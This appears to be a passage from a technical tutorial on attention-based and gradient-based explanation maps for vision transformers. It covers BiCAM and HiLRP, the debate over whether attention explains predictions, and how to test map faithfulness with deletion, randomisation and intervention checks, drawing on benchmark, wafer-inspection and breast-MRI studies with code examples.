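BiCAM, the method introduced in *What Helps---and What Hurts*, keeps negative contributions. For each head in a layer, it takes the dot product of every token's value with the gradient at the head's CLS output, then multiplies it by the CLS attention weight:

M_j = Σ over layers and heads of α_j (v_j · g)

BiCAM adds up the last two thirds of the layers (8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16) and keeps negative values. The calculation is nearly the CLS row of A ⊙ ∇A, except that α comes from a softmax with all scores divided by 2. This flattens the weights, so they differ from the ones the model used, and the contributions do not add up exactly as they did in the three-token example.

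One of the paper's examples is a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. For the class "tusker", BiCAM gives the elephant positive values and the zebra negative ones, and for "zebra" the signs reverse. A negative value means that a slightly stronger contribution from that patch would lower the class score. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a negative value does not prove that removing the zebra entirely would raise the "tusker" score.

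The paper reports ImageNet results for the deletion test and its reverse, which removes the least important patches first. The final score is the area under the reverse test's curve minus the area under the deletion test's curve. "LRP" here refers to Chefer's method. AGCAM weights each head's attention by class-specific gradients and keeps only positive evidence.

| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, VOC images with several classes |
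|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 | 0.1481 |
| LRP | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 | 0.4030 |
| AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 | 0.4270 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 | 0.4626 |

BiCAM has the best combined score, but AGCAM does slightly better on ImageNet when the most important patches are removed first. BiCAM's overall lead on ImageNet comes from ranking the unimportant patches better. Its signed scores help because they place patches that count against the class at the bottom of the ranking. Rollout falls furthest behind on images with several classes, as expected, because its map cannot change with the class.

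BiCAM adds up each layer's contributions at the positions where they occur, without tracing tokens back to the input, so it has the same mixing problem as a last-layer map. It still beats rollout. This agrees with Chefer's comparison, in which gradients and relevance mattered more than tracing.

The default settings are better suited to finding objects than to scoring well on deletion. On VOC, using 8 layers instead of all 12 raised IoU from 0.284 to 0.370 but lowered the deletion-based score from 0.475 to 0.463. Flattening the weights more strongly would also have raised the deletion-based score, to 0.490. Someone who wants a faithful map might therefore choose different settings from the paper's.

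A signed map needs a colour scale centred on zero. If the scale instead runs from the map's lowest value to its highest, neutral patches can look fairly bright. This may partly explain why BiCAM's ImageNet masks, made by rescaling the maps and thresholding them at 0.5, covered 93% of the object area but had a precision of only 59%.

### HiLRP for Swin, PVT and other hierarchical models

Rollout has no standard form for a model like Swin. The windows of one stage can be mapped back onto a full grid, but patch merging then replaces every four tokens with one, so the attention matrices of successive stages differ in size and cannot simply be multiplied. AttnLRP has no published rule for patch merging either. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sorts operations into four types to avoid needing new rules for every model.

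| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, patch merging | Divide relevance by contribution, with the γ-rule |
| Product of two computed matrices | QKᵀ, AV | Treat one factor as constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Layer normalisation, softmax | Treat the divisor or gate as constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, shifting windows | Move relevance with the entries |

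Patch merging concatenates four token vectors and multiplies the result by a matrix, so it is a reindexing step followed by a linear map. If each step conserves relevance, the whole chain does too, so a new model requires a new proof only if it contains an operation outside the four types already covered. State-space models would require a new proof, as would the global normalisation in MobileViT.

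HiLRP uses the CP-LRP rule for attention. In an experiment by Nishankar and colleagues, this rule kept 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule. Conservation is only approximate in practice because biases and the constants that prevent division by zero absorb some relevance. On ViT-B, the softmax rule found objects better even though its conservation error was more than twice as large, so a map that accounts for more of the class score does not always look better.

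A map can look right even when the method fails to conserve relevance. When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five hierarchical models by using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing, the total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, since values that sum to zero still have a maximum. One cause of these failures is a normalisation layer that the code has not modified. Some of timm's normalisation classes define their own `forward` method, so changing the parent class does not affect them. HiLRP stops with an error if such a layer runs unmodified. It also records the ratio of total relevance to the class score at each stage, a check worth doing for any LRP method.

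### Which methods need a backward pass through eager attention

Rollout, flow and the basic form of RFEM need only the attention matrices, so they work with any of the extraction methods in the earlier sections. The class-specific methods need more than the attention matrices.

| Method | Negative evidence in the map | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, flow, RFEM | No | None |
| Class-specific RFEM | No | Through eager attention |
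| Chefer's method | No | Through eager attention, plus a relevance pass |
| AGCAM | No | Through eager attention |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Modified, through an explicit softmax and matrix products |
| BiCAM | Yes | Ordinary; needs the gradient at each head's CLS output |
| HiLRP | Yes | Modified, with the attention matrix detached |

After a fused attention pass, automatic differentiation cannot supply ∇A, the gradient with respect to the attention matrix. It can still be computed as GVᵀ, where G is the gradient with respect to the head's output and V is the head's value matrix. BiCAM also works with fused attention, since it needs only the CLS token's attention weights, the values and the gradient at the input to the output projection.

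HiLRP's published procedure detaches the attention matrix A before multiplying it by the values, which requires eager attention. Detaching the queries and keys before calling a fused kernel should have the same effect, because gradients then flow only to the values.

Keeping a gradient for every attention matrix doubles the memory figures given earlier, to more than 51 GB for a 1,024-pixel image in ViT-L/16. For large images, it is better to process each layer's gradient in a backward hook and keep only the head average, or to use a method that needs only the CLS row.

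## Testing whether a map explains a prediction

The main dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began in 2019, a year before the first ViT, and concerned text classifiers. Some of its arguments apply directly to vision transformers, while others need new measurements.

### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their tests used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The classifier receives an average of these vectors, weighted by a single row of attention weights.

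Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. With a recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference, because its vector at one word's position can contain information from every other word.

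To test the second property, they shuffled the weights, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They often found such weights. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the prediction stayed the same. Positive cases in a diabetes dataset were an exception, probably because a few words determine the prediction in those cases.

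Different attention weights can easily produce the same total contribution to a class score. The three-token head from the first section has weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and with an output gradient of (1, −2), its tokens contribute a total of 0.131. Weights of 0, 0.710 and 0.290 give the same total, although the token that had the most attention now gets none.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A prediction can also have more than one adequate explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not rule out the original set as an explanation. Finally, weights vary between training runs, and that variation must be measured before an alternative can be called unusually different.

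"Attention is not not Explanation" first replaces the learned attention weights with uniform ones. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the learned weights had almost no effect there to explain. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a second model to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb film reviews, its weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.693, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. So a trained model can make the same predictions with very different attention.

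However, the rival model's attention weights were less useful in a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by giving fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately and measuring its F1 score.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
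| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four datasets, so they contained information about which words matter. This result is compatible with Jain and Wallace's main warning. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the rival models should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but that attention can still provide a plausible one.

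### What carries over to vision transformers

The argument about mixing carries over directly, because a ViT's patch tokens also take in information from one another in every layer.

The existence of other attention weights that give the same output is weak evidence against a map, because every head in the last layer of ViT-B/16 has such alternatives, whether its map is a good explanation or a bad one. Keeping a head's CLS output and the sum of its weights fixed imposes 65 linear conditions on the 197 weights in the CLS row, which leaves at least 132 independent directions in which the row can change. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid row with exactly the same output. How much the alternatives can differ from the original weights depends on the value vectors and has to be measured.

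Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights also applies here. With the keys fixed, the 64 numbers of the CLS query determine all 197 weights, so the head cannot produce most of the alternative rows of weights.

The correlations and the results for uniform weights and random seeds don't carry over to vision transformers. A ViT-B/16 has 144 attention matrices, while the LSTM had one row of attention weights, so a uniform-weights test should target the layer or head that the map shows. If accuracy hardly falls when that layer or head weights all patches equally, its attention weights explain little about the prediction.

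Noise in another importance measure also limits how closely attention can agree with it. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, used Kernel SHAP, which estimates each patch's importance from many partly masked copies of an image. They ran it twice on the same ViT-B/32 models, with 500 copies per image each time. The top-ten patches from the two runs had an average IoU of only 0.211, compared with about 0.12 expected for two random sets of ten from 49 patches. A low correlation between attention and such a measure may therefore be weak evidence about attention.

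### State the claim and choose the class

Correct extraction is enough to show which patches the last layer's CLS token gives the most weight, but showing that the model answered "zebra" because of those patches requires a test for a specific class. To explain the model's answer, that class should be the one the model predicted. When the model is wrong, a test for the true class doesn't explain the answer it gave.

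Raw attention and rollout give the same map for every class, so they are at a disadvantage against maps made for one class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this disadvantage with a ViT that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes to make the method class-agnostic. Grad-CAM, one of these methods, weights the channels of a late feature map by the gradient of the class score. Gradient rollout adds gradients to attention rollout.

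| Map | Deletion score, one class (lower is better) | Deletion score, no class |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |

Without class information, gradient rollout did no better than plain attention, and Grad-CAM did worse. Much of the advantage of gradient methods in this test therefore came from class information.

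### Compare with maps that ignore the image

A random ranking is the minimum baseline, but many useless maps can beat it because photographers put their subjects in the middle. A fairer control is a fixed map, either a bright spot in the centre or the average of the method's maps over other images.

Such fixed patterns can account for a large part of a score. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained a ViT to output an importance value for each patch, using Kernel SHAP maps as the training targets, and transferred this ability to models for other datasets. When they repeated the training with the target maps shuffled between images, they still got 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. A model can therefore improve its rank correlation over all patches mainly by learning where important patches usually are.

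If a map beats both the random and the fixed baseline, it contains information about the particular image. It could still describe the image's content rather than how the model uses it, since an edge detector might also beat both baselines.

### Run deletion and insertion

The insertion test, the counterpart of the deletion test, starts with an empty image and adds patches, most important first. The two tests measure different things. Suppose a photograph shows two zebras, either of which is enough for the classifier. A map that highlights only one would do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the remaining zebra keeps the class probability high.

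In a plain ViT, the simplest way to remove a patch is to drop its token before the first layer. This has the same effect on the CLS token as masking attention to the patch in every layer.

```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def curve(model, x, ranking, target, steps=20, insert=False):
    # x: one image; ranking: patch indices, most important first
    p, probs = model.num_prefix_tokens, []
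    for s in range(steps + 1):
        k = round(len(ranking) * s / steps)
        patches = ranking[:k] if insert else ranking[k:]
        keep = torch.cat([torch.arange(p), patches.cpu().sort().values + p])
        hook = model.blocks[0].register_forward_pre_hook(
            lambda m, args: (args[0][:, keep], *args[1:]))
        probs.append(model(x).softmax(dim=-1)[0, target].item())
        hook.remove()
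    return torch.tensor(probs)

probs = curve(model, x, ranking, target)
area = torch.trapezoid(probs, dx=1 / 20)      # low is good for deletion
```

The function is written for timm models with learned position vectors and a CLS output. Models with rotary embeddings would also need the rotation angles for the remaining patches. The area depends on how confident the model is, so the map's ranking is best judged by comparing its area with the areas the function gives for several random rankings and the fixed map.

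If a map passes, the prediction depends more on the map's top patches as a group than on the baselines' top patches, for this class and this way of removing patches. This doesn't show that every bright patch matters.

### Check how the test removes patches

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compares the faithfulness of gradient and attention maps on plain ViTs. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much such a comparison can depend on how patches are removed. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or masked the patches' attention. The table gives deletion scores for class-specific maps.

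| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, every method scored about the same as a random order. An even guess among the model's three classes would give a probability of 0.33, so a score of 0.355 means that confidence fell to near chance almost immediately, whichever patches were removed first. The black value was far below any intensity in the test scans, so the model was probably reacting to the strange patches rather than the missing tissue. Attention masking separated the methods from a random order much more clearly.

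Either gradient rollout or Grad-CAM ranked first, depending on the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap throughout, so these data do not show which is better. For GMAR, another gradient-weighted rollout, the paper reports a deletion score under attention masking of 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another. This difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

Attention masking can make an attention map look faithful even when the content of its top-ranked patch is irrelevant. This can happen when the patch is a do-nothing sink. Removing attention to such a sink does harm, as described earlier, so the prediction may fall steeply. Checking for sinks before the test, or repeating the test with a neutral fill, helps expose the problem.

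Retraining the model on images with the patches removed avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues did this, and Poolpol and colleagues report that several explanation methods performed about the same as random rankings. But a retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so the result describes a different model.

Patch size affects the score because a coarse map cannot isolate a small feature. Suppose a prediction depends entirely on one 4×4-pixel patch in a 64×64 image. With a perfect map on a 16×16 grid, the test removes that patch first, after deleting 0.4% of the image. A map on a 2×2 grid can only identify the quarter of the image that contains the patch. If the test removes that quarter in random order, it reaches the patch after deleting 12.5% of the image on average. The second map scores worse although it is as accurate as its grid allows.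 Methods should therefore be compared on a common grid, ideally by averaging the finer maps down to the coarser one.

### Randomise the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when we randomize the model's learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this sanity check for saliency maps in 2018 and found that some methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. The function below shuffles a ViT's weights from a chosen layer onwards, which keeps their overall distribution.

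```python
import copy

@torch.no_grad()
def shuffle_from(model, first):
    m = copy.deepcopy(model)              # copy before adding hooks
    for block in m.blocks[first:]:
        for w in block.parameters():
            order = torch.randperm(w.numel())
            w.copy_(w.flatten()[order].view_as(w))
    return m
```

The rank correlation between the maps before and after shuffling should fall to roughly the level between maps of two unrelated images. It need not fall to zero, because all the maps may share a bias towards the centre.

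Raw attention fails one version of this check by construction, because randomising the classifier ruins the prediction but leaves the attention map and the rollout map unchanged. Randomising the last layer's value projection, output projection or MLP also has no effect on either map, since that layer's attention weights are computed only from its queries and keys.

Scores for how well a map overlaps with objects need the same control. In the DINO experiments described earlier, an untrained ViT-S/16 reached most of the supervised model's score.

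Passing the check shows that the map depends on learned weights. It does not show that the prediction depends on the highlighted patches.

### Measure stability

If a small amount of noise leaves the prediction unchanged, it should not move the map's bright patches. Cosine similarity is a common way to compare maps, but it tends to overstate how similar attention maps are because their weights are all positive. Two nearly flat maps have a similarity close to 1 even if the small variations within them are unrelated, so it is better to subtract each map's mean first.

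If the image is rotated or shifted, a map that follows the object should move with it, so the code should undo the rotation or shift before comparing the maps. Otherwise the test favours a map that stays in the same place whatever the image contains.

Stability between training runs also matters when a claim is about a type of model rather than one checkpoint. The attention weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight LSTMs were similar on short film-review sentences but quite different on negative diabetes cases.

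A stable map is reproducible under the changes tested. A constant map is perfectly stable, so stability counts in a map's favor only if the map has already outperformed the fixed baseline.

### Intervene on the attended patches

The most direct test changes what the model receives from the attended patches and records the new output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, proposed a simple version for single weights. They remove the most-attended item i\* and a random item r in separate runs, then compare the effects:

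ΔJS = JS(p, q_i\*) − JS(p, q_r)

Here p is the original output distribution, q is the distribution after a removal, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. A negative result means that removing the random item changed the output distribution more.

The three-token head shows how this can happen. Removing the first token, which receives two thirds of the attention, raises the class score from 0.131 to 0.193. Removing the third token, which receives only 9%, raises it to 0.342, a change more than three times as large.

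For a ViT, the comparison should use several random patches and repeat the removal with values swapped in from another image. If swapping the tested patches changes the class score more than swapping random ones, the prediction depends on something specific to this image at the tested positions. In layers after the first, the swapped values may contain information from other patches, so testing a claim about the pixels also requires changing the input patches.

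### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, with an exact outline of each object. They report Rollout and AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16, the one model with a CLS token and global attention matrices. The table shows some of the results for that model. LIME and RISE estimate importance from many partly masked copies of the image, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies.

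| Method on ViT-B/16 | Brightest point in the object's box | Share of the map inside the outline | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.926 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 | 0.015 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 | −0.034 |
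| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.677 | −0.051 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | – | – |

Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box only slightly more often than a random point. Its maps were also nearly flat, which makes stability easy to achieve. The flatness fits the earlier finding that repeated averaging can make the rows of the rollout matrix alike.

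The box test is a poor measure of localisation. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a map needs only one bright point near the middle to succeed. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but only 51%, 60% and 55% of its maps' total brightness fell inside the objects' outlines. No method exceeded 60% on any backbone. The benchmark did not compute this stricter score for rollout, so the box test is the only evidence that rollout localises poorly. A low score on such an easy test is still informative.

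Method rankings correlated only weakly between backbones, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 on the box test. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but 0.55 on an EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. A method that works on Swin may therefore not work on a plain ViT.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about faithfulness. One of its two measures, Faithfulness Correlation, hides small random sets of pixels and compares their total importance with the change in output. Average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images varied by about 0.23, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Each set held 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, which may be too few to affect the prediction. The other measure, the Faithfulness Estimate in the table, ranked rollout last on ViT-B/16, but the differences between methods were not significant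 after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

Two of the benchmark's choices may also have hurt AttnLRP. The benchmark took the absolute value of every map, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. It also describes the basic rule for linear layers, but Achtibat and colleagues found that nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage on ViTs came from the γ-rule.

Software also affects test scores. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a minimal implementation and 100 images, its average sensitivity was 0.27, compared with 1.94 in the main results.

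### Does rollout suit a transformer because it reads its routing?

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, make a more favourable case for rollout. They argue that a map tends to be more faithful when its method uses the same operations that the model uses to route information. A plain ViT routes information through attention matrices, so rollout should suit it. Swin and convolutional networks keep a spatial feature map to the end, so Grad-CAM should suit them.

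They tested this on WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps that mark each chip as working or failed. They trained four models, three times each, to sort 64×64-pixel maps into nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge, and tested 594 maps per model. The ViT used 4×4-pixel patches. Rollout on the ViT had the best deletion score, 0.211, compared with 0.432 for Grad-CAM on Swin and 0.495 and 0.525 for Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks. Rollout also had the best insertion score, 0.693, while the others scored at most 0.534.

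The advantage remained on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly, so the ViT's weaker accuracy does not explain it. The next table adds two controls (from one training run per model) and a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains colour photographs of products with outlined defects. The models used for MVTec AD started from ImageNet weights.

| Model and map | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, random order | Wafers, blurred fill | MVTec deletion | MVTec overlap with defects |
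|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

On wafers with zero fill, rollout was far better than random, but Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks was not. On one network, Grad-CAM put its bright area in nearly the same corner of every wafer, a failure that a fixed-map baseline would expose. Grad-CAM still looked stable, with an average similarity of 0.834 between maps of slightly altered wafers.

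Comparing methods on the same ViT is the better test of the argument, because it holds the model constant.

| Method on ViT-Tiny | Wafer deletion | MVTec deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer CLS attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

(The wafer scores for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one.)

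These results support rollout as a useful map for this ViT on wafers, but they don't support the proposed explanation for its success. Last-layer attention is closer to what the model computes than rollout is, yet it scored worse. RISE uses nothing from inside the model and scored best. Jia and colleagues accept that using the model's own routing doesn't guarantee the best map, and describe their hypothesis as a guide to which methods suit which models. Even in that form, the hypothesis must account for rollout coming last on MVTec, where the ViT still routed information by attention.

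The fill may be a simpler explanation for part of the wafer result. Zero means "not part of the wafer", so zeroing a cluster of failed chips erases the defect completely, and a map that only highlights failed chips would do well. Rollout's maps correlated with the defects at 0.318, while Grad-CAM's stayed below 0.05. The study did not test a ranking that puts failed chips first, which would need no model. Blurring leaves traces of the cluster, and rollout's advantage disappeared when the study used blurring instead of zeroing. The study reports no random ranking for the blurred fill, so a score of 0.693 could be better or worse than chance.

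The size of the masked cells also affects RISE scores. On MVTec, the ViT had the best score of the four models with an 8×8 grid of cells (0.656) and the worst with a 16×16 grid (0.989). The 16×16 score comes from 50 images instead of 200, but the reversal is large.

The results of the audit and the benchmark are compatible, despite their different tone. Rollout can pick out compact defects when applied to a small ViT trained from scratch on simple images, and still locate objects poorly in photographs when applied to a larger ViT. Neither result justifies using rollout on a new dataset without testing it on that dataset.

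### Medical images and clinicians' regions

On MVTec, rollout had the best overlap with the outlined defects but the worst deletion score. The same mismatch occurs in medical studies, where it matters more because a clinician may trust a prediction when the map highlights the lesion. Overlap with a region that a clinician marked is evidence that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

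In the breast MRI study's examples, how a map looked was not a reliable guide to its method's deletion score. In a malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores over the whole test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout gave visibly different maps but had the same overall deletion score. The maps were compared only visually, since Poolpol and colleagues did not measure overlap with lesion outlines.

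Plain attention contained some information about the model's decisions. Last-layer attention and rollout both beat a random order by about 0.1 on deletion. On insertion they scored 0.562 and 0.565, against 0.505 for a random order, but the confidence intervals overlapped. These results come from 116 test scans and a model that was right only 57% of the time, so they don't establish how well attention would explain a stronger classifier.

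The model recognised only 53% of malignant cases. In a case it missed, an attention map could still highlight the tumour, and a reader might take the highlight as support for the model's wrong answer. The map would not show whether the highlighted region counted as evidence for or against cancer.

Lesion-free scans raise another problem, because no single region shows that a lesion is absent. The same problem appeared in the wafer study, where rollout's deletion score was 0.593 on wafers without a defect pattern, compared with an average of 0.163 on the rest. Pooling such cases with the others can hide the fact that the map works only for some classes.

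Other medical studies have reached mixed conclusions. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Wollek and colleagues found in 2023 that attention-based maps for collapsed lungs did well on quantitative tests and that radiologists considered them useful. Radiologists' opinions don't show whether the maps are faithful, so a study has to test that separately. Barekatain and Glocker tested faithfulness for medical ViTs in 2025, but they used only two explanation methods and only two-dimensional images.

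A medical evaluation should report overlap with clinicians' outlines and deletion scores separately, for each class and for correct and incorrect predictions. If a map misses the lesion but removing its highest-scoring patches sharply lowers the model's confidence, the classifier may be relying on something other than disease, such as a mark left by the scanner.
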